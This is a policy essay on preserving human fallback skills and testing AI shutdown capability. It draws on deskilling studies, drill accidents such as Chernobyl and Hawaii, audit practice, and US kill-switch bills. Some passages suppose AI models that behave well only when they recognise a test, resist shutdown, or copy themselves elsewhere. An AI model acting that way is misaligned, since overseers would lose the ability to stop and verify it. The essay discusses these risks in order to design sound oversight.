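*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with some of the automation turned off. Only two said they ever practised with all the flying aids off, but the group's instrument scanning and handling of the controls were mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks that the computers normally handle, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising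 a failed instrument.

About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20% of the answers had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7% when pilots flew without the main aids. How much pilots' minds wandered under automation was linked to how well they did the mental tasks. This suggests that people who actively check a machine's work keep more of their skill than those who just let it run. The study was small, though, and it didn't test the same pilots before they used automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 57 Airbus pilots and found that the amount of practice and training significantly affected how well they flew by hand.

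The US aviation regulator, the FAA, issued safety alerts about manual flying in 2013 and 2017, according to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. This advice is not legally binding, so airlines may decide how much practice their pilots get.

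### Doctors whose AI was taken away

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, in one of the Lancet journals, gives the most direct evidence that AI can weaken experienced professionals' skills. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out suspicious growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

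The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that measured this loss directly, and it lists several weaknesses in that study. There was no comparison group, and a change in the patients or the season could explain the fall. If AI did cause it, regular practice didn't prevent it, because the doctors still averaged about 11 unassisted examinations a month each (648 ÷ 19 ÷ 3). The change was so quick that it looks more like relaxed attention than forgetting, though the study can't show which it was.

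A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
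|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. AI therefore helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but had no lasting effect on their skill. The trial's measurements were planned in advance and covered more examinations than the Polish study. However, three of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations each in the last phase. The results for experienced doctors are also compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, so it is still unclear whether they lose skill to AI.

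### People who never learned

The operators of Unit 1 at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had never gained practical experience with its two isolation condensers, which cool the reactor without pumps. Steam flows through pipes in a tank of water, turns back into liquid and returns to the reactor by gravity. The Japanese government's investigation committee found that nobody on duty on 11 March 2011 had ever run one in a real emergency.

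The condensers started automatically after the earthquake. About 11 minutes later the operators stopped them, because the reactor was cooling faster than the permitted 55°C an hour, and then switched one of them on and off. It was off when the tsunami cut the power and disabled the instruments. That evening, when some indicator lights came back on, the operators opened the valves and saw steam above the building. When the steam stopped, they feared the tank was empty and closed a valve again. An inspection months later found the tank more than half full. During the accident, managers at the plant's emergency centre believed the condenser was cooling the reactor.

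The Science Council of Japan (2017) listed the condenser's operation among the key issues that could have kept the accident from becoming severe. But even a more experienced crew might not have saved the reactor, because the loss of power had also triggered a signal to close other valves, some of which the crew couldn't reach. Such a crew would probably have realised sooner that the condenser wasn't working, and the managers could then have started looking for another way to cool the reactor.

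AI could create the same gap in ordinary jobs, because a newcomer can produce finished work from the first day without learning how to do it. Several experiments have given people AI help and then tested them without it:

| Who was tested | Result without AI |
|---|---|
| Software engineers learning a new code library | Scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who learned without AI |
| High-school students practising mathematics | Did worse than students who had no AI, but a tutor designed to guide them largely prevented the harm |
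| 354 people solving fractions | Did worse and gave up more readily |
| 211 people in a supervised study | Scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain lasted a week |
| 117 people writing essays | No detectable difference in what they had learned |

The results for engineers, the supervised study and the essays come from *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such experiments. The mathematics result is from a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises that study and a 2024 study that found no later loss of skill. The fractions experiment is from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). The researchers removed the AI without warning, much as a halt would.

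The way people used AI may explain why the results differ. In the supervised study, people who asked the AI to explain concepts did best, while those who had it write text lost their gains when they no longer had it. Engineers who delegated their work also learned less than those who engaged with it. But participants chose how to use the AI, so keener learners may have asked for more explanations. The puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), has the same problem. Participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but those who asked for help may have been weaker to begin with.

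These experiments mostly lasted hours or weeks, and none followed trainees for years into their careers. Training with AI may even help in some jobs. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI performed later colonoscopies better, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

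### Posts that no longer exist

Suppose an insurance office once handled 1,000 claims a day with 40 people, each doing 25, and now handles the same number with AI and 10 people. During a halt, those 10 could process 250 claims a day if they had kept all their skill, or 200 if they had become a fifth slower. Practice could recover at most 50 claims a day, and handling the other 750 would take 30 more people.

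Recent data suggest that such jobs may be disappearing through slower hiring. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The US Census Bureau paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points, and earnings by 13%, among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI.

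The missing-jobs report presents AI only as a possible cause of the shortfall. The pre-pandemic trend might not have continued even without AI, and higher interest rates also discouraged hiring. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations up to 2025 and found slower wage growth where people used AI heavily, but no detectable effect on employment. Its averages for whole occupations could miss a fall in hiring among the young. None of these studies counts the jobs that a fallback would need, and some missing jobs, such as marketing analysts at a bank, would matter little in a halt.

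Slower hiring would still weaken fallbacks. If 10% of the insurance office's original 40 handlers left the workforce each year, about 24 would remain after five years and 14 after ten. A government could keep a register of people who know the manual work, but they would need refresher training, and the register would shrink unless newcomers learned the work too. Sweden had this problem when it rebuilt its civil defence after most of the experienced officials had retired.

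### How much practice keeps a skill alive?

The best evidence on practice schedules comes from CPR. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019) randomly assigned 167 people to practise every month, or every 3, 6 or 12 months. Each session allowed up to three two-minute attempts with feedback. A year later, 58% of the monthly group could perform excellent CPR, compared with 26% of the three-month group, 21% of the six-month group and 15% of the yearly group.

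The American Heart Association recommends refresher sessions after a conventional resuscitation course, citing seven randomised trials that support intervals of one to six months. But monthly practice isn't always necessary. In *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, 43 medical students did equally well whether they practised every three or six months, although a study that small could miss a real difference. The review *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies* suggests that two minutes of practice a month may be enough for CPR, but finds no strong evidence for an ideal schedule.

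If a hospital can spare each clerk 24 hours a year to practice working without AI, two hours a month would probably maintain skills better than one three-day exercise. The longer exercise would still help find backlogs and tired staff. Frequent practice can be hard to sustain, and in one CPR trial attendance fell as sessions became more frequent. Building the two hours into a normal shift would avoid the attendance problem, as long as someone checked the work.

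Monthly practice is only a starting point, because CPR is a short physical task and mental skills seem to fade faster. The hospital could count the mistakes clerks make in the first half hour of each session and hold sessions more often if the number rises. It could also ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, which would exercise their judgement every day while keeping the AI as a check. Trainees would need longer supervised periods without AI, because they have to learn the skill before they can maintain it.

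Practice periods also reveal staff shortages. If a department has to borrow people from other departments to get through two hours without AI, it needs more staff before it can rely on the fallback in a halt, when those departments would have nobody to lend.

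## When have drills and safety tests caused harm?

Regular practice without AI would maintain people's skills, but it can also hurt people. A test can push a system into a dangerous state or leave it impaired, and a drill can look so real that people respond as if it were an emergency. Most tests end without incident and nobody counts them, so the well-known accidents are better evidence of how tests cause harm than of how often they do.

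### Chernobyl: a test that went on after its plan had failed

When a nuclear plant loses outside power, its diesel generators need time to start. Engineers at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could run the pumps in the meantime. Earlier trials had given unsatisfactory results, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Staff planned another for 25 April 1986, with the reactor producing 700 megawatts of heat. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by safety experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes most of what followed.

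1. At 2 pm staff disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test programme required. They then ran the reactor at half power for about 11 hours, which was not part of the plan, and left that system off.
2. At 12:28 am on 26 April, while staff were reducing the power, it fell to 30 megawatts. They could raise it only to about 200.
3. They changed the test to suit the lower power instead of stopping. By then they had withdrawn almost all the control rods, which slow the reaction when they are inside the core.
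4. At 1:23 am they cut off the steam to the turbine. The four pumps it powered slowed down, so less water flowed through the core and more of it boiled. In this type of reactor, extra steam can speed up the reaction.
5. Staff pressed the emergency shutdown button 36 seconds later. The rods needed 18 seconds to enter fully, and their graphite sections at first strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. The reactor exploded within seconds.

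About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and fallout contaminated large parts of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia.

Soviet officials initially blamed the operators almost entirely, but by 1992 the IAEA experts put more weight on the reactor's design. Engineers at another plant had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983, and the chief designer had promised a correction but never made one. The operators also had no convenient way to see how much control they had left, because the computer that calculated it was 50 metres from their desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

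Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that staff had carried out all the necessary safety measures in advance. The IAEA experts agreed with him on some points. They accepted that plant rules allowed staff to disconnect the emergency cooling, and they thought this had not affected the accident. But the preparations were for a test at 700 megawatts, so they did not justify running it at 200. The experts' strongest criticism was that staff made unapproved changes on the spot, although they knew the plant was in a very different condition from the one they had planned for. The experts wrote that if a procedure fails, the test should stop while people evaluate any change through a process prepared beforehand.

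The shutdown button was supposed to work in any emergency, but pressing it probably made the accident worse. A test therefore needs a way of stopping that works in the conditions the test creates.

### Facebook: a measurement that cut the network

A test meant only to measure something can do great damage. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, Facebook issued a command to assess the spare capacity of the network that connects its data centres, and the command disconnected all of them. An internal audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug, according to Engadget's *Facebook explains how its October 4th outage started*.

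A safety feature then spread the damage. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, withdrew from the internet automatically when they could no longer reach a data centre. Engineers lost many of their repair tools because those tools needed the same servers. In a statement that members of the network engineers' mailing list NANOG (2021) analysed the next day, the company said its separate emergency network was down too. Engineers also had trouble getting into the data centres, according to Communications of the ACM. The monitoring firm ThousandEyes measured an outage of more than seven hours.

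Facebook's engineers wrote afterwards that they had often practised switching off whole regions, and that these drills helped them restore service without a sudden surge of traffic. But they had never rehearsed losing the network between the data centres.

### Three Mile Island: valves that stayed closed after a test

At about 4 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps that normally supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Three emergency pumps started automatically, but a closed valve blocked each of the two emergency lines. The plant's licence forbade running the reactor with those valves closed. Staff had most likely closed them two days earlier to test the emergency pumps and never reopened them, although investigators couldn't prove it.

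Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noticed that the emergency pumps were running. He missed the two lights showing that the valves were closed, one of which was under a yellow maintenance tag. Staff took eight minutes to discover the closed valves. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that nobody systematically checked the valves' positions when shifts changed. With eight-hour shifts, about five crews would have taken over the plant since the test. The warning lights were also easy to overlook. One shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

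The partial meltdown happened because another valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation reduced the emergency flow into the reactor. The commission concluded that the closed valves, which cut off emergency feedwater for eight minutes, added to the confusion but made no significant difference to the outcome. Still, the test had left the pumps useless, even though they had probably passed it. American regulators afterwards told plants to have a second qualified person verify that equipment was ready to return to service.

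### NORAD: simulated missiles on the real screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a mass Soviet attack that came from a test scenario in the live warning computers. Software that simulated an attack was running in a test, and its output moved to the live display for reasons nobody could explain. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape as a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that investigators couldn't reproduce the failure after months of work.

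The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the nuclear bomber force. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter about the response in a report attached to William Odom's memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officials noticed that satellites and radars were detecting nothing, although the display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. They judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. However, headlines from a later National Security Archive release describe NORAD concluding after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". Brown's account may therefore make the response look more orderly than it was, but in both versions the independent sensors were the main protection against a mistake.

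Brown prohibited connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. NORAD also set up a separate test site for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

Seven months later, another kind of test caused trouble. To check its communication lines, NORAD regularly sent messages in the same format as a real missile warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 a faulty part replaced some zeros with other digits, and bomber crews started their engines. Engineers ran the computers for three days to find the fault, and on 6 June they reproduced it, which set off the bomber force's precautions again. NORAD changed the line checks to ordinary test messages, so a stray digit could no longer turn one into a warning, and required its commander to approve every alert before it went out.

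### Able Archer 83: an exercise that a rival watched

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1983, Soviet forces reacted to a Western exercise even though it went as planned.

Able Archer was a yearly NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) recounts that year's script, in which a war that began in Yemen spread until Soviet forces attacked Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. While NATO staff worked through it in early November, real Soviet air units went on alert. The *Editorial Note* in the State Department's official history describes an order for each fighter-bomber regiment in East Germany to arm one squadron and have it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If every regiment obeyed, at least 108 aircraft were armed.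 American intelligence also learned that the alert of another Soviet air army, based in Poland, included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised his commander not to raise the alert level of real American aircraft. He learned of the nuclear preparations only in December. He later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known.

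American intelligence analysts judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war and that their public alarm was propaganda. In 1990 a presidential advisory board found those judgments far too confident and concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger", according to the National Security Archive (2015). The board relied partly on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB defector who described a worldwide search for signs of a surprise attack.

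Miles (2020) disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. He found that the Soviet project to detect such an attack was nowhere near operational in 1983, and that Warsaw Pact observers followed Able Archer calmly. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* presents records that it argues show Soviet military leaders genuinely feared a pre-emptive strike. The State Department had removed 15 pages about the exercise when it republished its history.

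The air alert is well documented, but it could have been a precaution, and it isn't evidence that the Soviet leadership considered striking first. The official historians thought the motive remained unclear, which seems fair. The exercise was risky even if Miles is right about the leadership, because each side's aircraft could have reacted to the other's. The timing added to the risk, because Soviet aircraft stayed on the ground for days before 7 November, a national holiday, which gave American analysts an innocent explanation for a warning sign. Perroots suggested moving the exercise away from the holiday.

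### Hawaii: a drill that said it was not one

At 8:07 am on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The state's emergency agency had been running a surprise drill during a shift change. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telephones, investigated the alert.

A night supervisor telephoned the day staff, pretending to be from the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise" repeated three times, but the middle used the text of a real alert, including the sentence "This is not a drill." The day supervisor knew about the drill but thought it was for the night staff, so he wasn't there to supervise. One officer believed the attack was real and sent the alert. The software required him to confirm it but didn't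 require a second person's approval.

Residents waited 38 minutes for a correction on their phones, because the agency had never prepared a message for cancelling a false alert. The agency later required two officers to approve every alert, gave supervisors advance notice of drills and wrote a cancellation message.

People can also mistake an emergency for a drill. On 11 September 2001, the air defence centre in New York State was in the middle of a large exercise when air traffic controllers called to report a hijacking. Staff at the centre first asked whether it was "real-world or exercise", and the caller confirmed within seconds that it was real. The official commission on the attacks concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response, because extra staff were on duty.

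### Lifeboat drills

Drills can harm people even when nobody misunderstands them and no experiment fails. In 2001 Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reviewed ten years of accidents involving lifeboats and their launching gear. The accidents killed 12 seafarers, 16% of all the deaths on merchant ships in the branch's records, and injured 87 people. All of them happened during training or testing, with experienced crew doing or supervising the work.

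Part of the danger came from the hooks that many lifeboats hang from. Crews can open these hooks while the boat's weight is still on them, in case rough seas keep the lines tight in an emergency. If somebody resets a hook wrongly after a drill, it can open next time while the boat is high above the water.

International rules used to require the crew to be on board when a lifeboat was lowered in its three-monthly drill. Since July 2006 they have allowed the crew to lower it empty and board it on the water. Later rules made shipowners replace unsafe hooks by 2019. Neither change would have prevented every accident. In 2013 a cable broke as the cruise ship Thomson Majesty was raising a lifeboat in the Canary Islands, and five of the eight crew members in it died. Investigators found corrosion inside the cable. The drill exposed a fault that might have killed many more people in an evacuation,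 but raising the boat empty would have exposed it too.

### What a live AI drill would need

An organisation that switches off AI for practice could repeat most of these mistakes. The table translates the safeguards.

| Accident | Safeguard | Version for an AI drill |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Written conditions for starting and stopping | The hospital postpones if fewer nurses arrive than it planned for |
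| Facebook | A way back that doesn't depend on what staff are testing | Engineers can restart the AI with accounts and phones that work without it |
| Three Mile Island | A second person checks that everything is back in place | Someone who didn't disconnect the tools tries each one afterwards |
| NORAD | Separate channels and formats for tests | A practice order can't reach a switch that controls a live system |
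| Able Archer 83 | Notice to outsiders, and careful timing | The government tells foreign governments, and avoids elections and crises |
| Hawaii | Informed supervisors and a prepared cancellation | Both shifts' managers know, and a message ending the drill is ready to send |
| Lifeboats | An empty run first | Staff process last week's cases by hand before they treat today's |

A hospital drill may put patients at risk when the AI is switched back on. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a painkiller at 2 pm and records it on paper. At 3 pm the ward becomes too busy, and the manager ends the drill early. The AI has no record of the 2 pm dose and may recommend another. Staff would need to enter the paper records before anyone relied on the AI's advice again, so the hospital's stopping rule should end the drill while someone is still free to do that.

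Restoring the tools also needs care. If a drill disconnects 40 links between AI tools and other software, and staff have a 1% chance of forgetting to reconnect each one, the chance that at least one stays off is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 33%. A second person who catches nine out of ten omissions would cut that to about 4%. The second check helps much less if that person only reads the first person's completed checklist.

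Financial markets are vulnerable to many firms acting at once. If trading firms all switched off their pricing AI at the same minute, some might stop offering to buy or sell until people took over. One large sale could then move prices much further than usual, and investors might take the fall for bad news. Firms could practise when markets are closed, as in Wall Street's Saturday test, and then switch over in small groups on different days, following the chaos engineers' rule of limiting who a test can affect. American exchanges pause all trading when the main share index falls 7% in a day, so a drill should end long before that point.

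A national drill could also alarm a rival state. A government planning an attack might move its hospitals, banks and armed forces onto fallbacks first, in case of retaliation against its data centres. A large AI drill might look much the same from abroad. Since 1975 European states have agreed to announce large military manoeuvres in advance, originally those with more than 25,000 troops. An exercise for headquarters staff, such as Able Archer, would have fallen below that threshold. A similar agreement for AI drills would have to set its threshold by the number of systems switched off, because a handful of engineers could switch off a whole country's AI.

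Advance notice has drawbacks too. Criminal hackers would learn when defenders were working without their usual tools, so a country might keep AI on for cyber defence during its early drills, or notify other governments privately. Staff who know the date will prepare for it, which hides some of the faults a drill is meant to find. A possible compromise, based on the Hawaiian agency's reforms, is to tell every supervisor the date but not the staff.

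Advance notice may not be enough to reassure a rival, since Able Archer took place every year and Soviet units still armed their aircraft. Governments could also leave military systems out of the drill and keep a phone line open to the other side until the AI is back on.

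## Who checks that emergency capacity is real?

An organisation that grades its own drills decides what counts as a pass and whether to report a failure. Suppose a hospital's fallback works on 70% of the days when staff try it. If the manager repeats a failed drill up to twice and reports only the success, the chance of reporting a pass is 1 − 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or about 97%. The manager may do this without meaning to deceive anyone, because it is easy to think of the failed attempts as practice. AI developers are in a similar position. Somani and colleagues note that detecting a loss of control relies on the developers' own evaluations and monitoring, with limited outside validation.

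### What an outsider adds

In a witnessed test, an independent person watches and the first attempt counts. The witness should know the pass mark beforehand and see the raw result, such as the time the last server stopped, rather than a summary the organisation wrote later.

An unannounced test also leaves no time to prepare. The US Coast Guard uses such tests on ships and oil terminals. An officer describes a small imaginary spill and checks whether the company calls the right people and gets floating barriers to the site in time. A company that passes is exempt from another unannounced test for three years, which rewards preparation but also lets the company know it won't be tested during that period.

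An audit of records is cheaper than a live test because nobody has to stop work. The auditor compares documents that different people made for different purposes. If a nurse signed the log of a paper-charting drill on a day when the payroll shows her on holiday, the drill may never have happened. Records are weaker evidence than a live test of whether the fallback would work today.

Publishing the findings lets outsiders see whether the same faults keep coming back. To keep participants frank, a regulator could give an organisation a few months to correct a fault before naming it.

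### How the US evaluates plans around nuclear plants

After the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter made the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for judging whether states and counties could protect people living near nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges the plants themselves. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations, so some of the details below may change.

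At least every two years, each US nuclear plant rehearses an accident together with the state and the counties within about ten miles. The participants don't know the scenario. Plant staff read simulated instruments and declare an emergency, and county officials decide whether people should stay indoors or leave. FEMA's evaluators judge the work in the emergency centres against written criteria. They may also watch workers check volunteers for contamination, or ask a bus driver to explain the evacuation route. Nobody evacuates, so the exercise can't show whether the roads could carry the traffic.

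FEMA sorts the faults by severity. The worst, now called "Level 1 findings" and formerly "deficiencies", cast doubt on whether the authorities could protect the public. The state or county has 120 days to correct one, usually by repeating the failed task in front of evaluators. Lesser faults can wait until the next exercise. If the NRC finds that it no longer has reasonable assurance of public safety, and nobody corrects the problem within four months, it must decide whether to shut down the reactor or take some other action.

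A power company can therefore lose its income if a county fails, so the company has a reason to help. Plant owners also pay for the evaluations through fees, but FEMA chooses the evaluators.

FEMA's evaluations of nuclear plant drills have come under pressure. In February 1986 the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island held its exercise without the state or the county, both of which believed no evacuation could work, and company employees played the missing officials. FEMA's regional director, Frank Petrone, resigned two months later. He said officials in Washington had wanted him to delete from the report a statement that FEMA couldn't give reasonable assurance of public safety. The plant never entered commercial operation.

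Emergency plans can also pass official checks without being ready for use. James Lee Witt, a former head of FEMA, reviewed the plans around the Indian Point nuclear plant near New York City for the state. In 2003 he criticised them for focusing more on complying with regulations than on protecting people from radiation. FEMA and the NRC still accepted the plans that summer.

The exercises had also become predictable. Most ended with a large release of radioactivity so that evaluators could see every part of the response, and the NRC worried that responders had learned to expect one. Since 2011 its rules have required more varied scenarios over an eight-year cycle, including an armed attack, an accident that worsens quickly and one with little or no release.

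### Volkswagen and the predictable test

American regulators approved cars by measuring their exhaust in a laboratory, where each car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. From the 2009 models onwards, Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

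Engineers at West Virginia University, working for a nonprofit research group, found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally met it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled its cars in December 2014, but California's regulator found that the repaired cars still failed on the road. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

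More laboratory tests would only have produced more passes. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in testing environments, so an AI shutdown test could mislead in the same way even if no engineer intended it. A model might obey an instruction to stop when it recognises a drill and resist it otherwise. A test that cuts off the servers is harder to cheat because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. But the model could have copied itself elsewhere beforehand, so the witness would also need to look for copies.

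### Inspectors who practise against a host with something to hide

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. If it enters into force, it will allow inspectors to search up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of one. Nobody has carried out a real inspection under the treaty because it isn't in force yet. Its preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, uses field exercises to build and maintain the ability to carry out inspections.

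In November and December 2014 the CTBTO held one of these exercises beside the Dead Sea in Jordan. Inspectors brought about 150 tonnes of equipment and spent five weeks looking for evidence of an explosion in an imaginary country called Maridia. They didn't know what had happened there in the scenario. Other participants played Maridia's officials and argued with the inspectors over access. The treaty lets a country protect secrets unrelated to nuclear testing, for example by covering equipment, but the country must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors some other way. A separate team evaluated the exercise.

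After an exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008 exposed weaknesses, the organisation revised its procedures and equipment and held smaller exercises in Austria and Hungary before going to Jordan. These exercises test the inspectors, unlike FEMA's evaluations, which test emergency responders.

A worldwide AI halt would need inspectors too, since few governments would accept a rival's word that its data centres were off. Their job would be harder in one respect than checking for nuclear tests, because an underground nuclear explosion leaves radioactive gas and aftershocks that inspectors can find weeks later, while a data centre could restart an hour after they left. Inspectors would therefore have to leave instruments behind, such as meters on the power supply, and rehearse against a team that tries to fool them.

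### How much does a pass prove?

Suppose a fallback works with probability R each time, and each test is independent of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is R<sup>n</sup>. To claim a reliability of at least R with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough successes that a less reliable fallback would produce such a run no more than 5% of the time. That requires R<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln R

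For a reliability of 95% this gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 successes without a failure.

| Successes, no failures | Reliability that a tester can claim with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

One failure raises the number of tests needed for the 95% claim from 59 to 93. A county that rehearses every two years would take 118 years to complete 59 tests, and its staff and equipment would have changed by then. One successful drill can help find faults, but it is almost useless for measuring reliability.

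Pooling results from many organisations is quicker, but the tests are not independent if a single fault can make many of them fail together (common-cause failure). Suppose 59 hospitals use the same older program as their fallback. Each hospital's copy has its own 1% chance of failure, and on any given day there is a 10% chance that the supplier's login server is down, which stops them all. Each fallback is therefore 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, reliable. If the hospitals all test on the same day, the chance that all 59 pass is 0.9 × 0.99<sup>59</sup>, or about 50%. If the tests were independent, 59 fallbacks with 89% reliability would all pass only about once in a thousand tries.

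Testing on different days would expose that fault, but it wouldn't help if the login server itself relied on an AI model to screen out intruders, because the server would work on every test day and fail in the halt. Emissions tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars had the same weakness, since the cars met the limits only under test conditions.

### What the American bills ask for

In July 2026, no American rule required developers of the most powerful models to keep a working ability to intervene, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to change that on 23 July. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The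 company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the model running, cut off users and shut it down.

The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down. The company would have to preserve the model, notify its users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The department would have to verify compliance only after that confirmation, through an audit, on-site inspection or other forensic review. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

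The bill doesn't require periodic tests or drills. The department might read the duty to "maintain" a capability as including tests, or recommend them in the voluntary standards it would have to publish, but it wouldn't have to do either. It also couldn't use its emergency power to order a drill, because that power applies only once there is a real incident. Covered incidents exclude anything that happens during structured testing, so if a model resisted being switched off in a drill, the company probably wouldn't have to report it.

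Another clause excuses a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This sensibly makes it safer for companies to look for faults, but a company that never looks could arguably still qualify if it discovered the defect during an emergency. Under the bill, nonpublic information that companies submit would also be exempt from freedom of information requests, so outsiders might learn little about whether the switches work.

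The bill mentions continuity capacity only among the things the secretary must consider when writing the rules. These include moving an operation that depends on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. An earlier version would be no use in a general halt, and the bill puts no duty on users.

Ted Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it, but he will then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls. Broadband Breakfast also notes that the bill covers models that companies offer to others, while the Hugging Face breach, which came to light two days before the bill, began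 in a test of an unreleased model.

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, which would have the government's standards institute write standards and guidance for controlling AI agents. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act nine days later. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on overseeing advanced AI, could weaken outside checks, because as introduced it would bar states from adding new duties on third-party audits. A November summary from one of its sponsors described a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no revised text had followed. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House energy committee.

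### California's switch and the White House's auditors

California has come closest to requiring a tested kill switch for AI. A planned requirement for independent audits from 2030 was dropped from SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, after opposition, according to a California Assembly analysis. In September 2026, after a series of AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* asked officials and outside experts for advice on requiring a "kill switch" whose effectiveness an independent organisation would verify on an ongoing basis.

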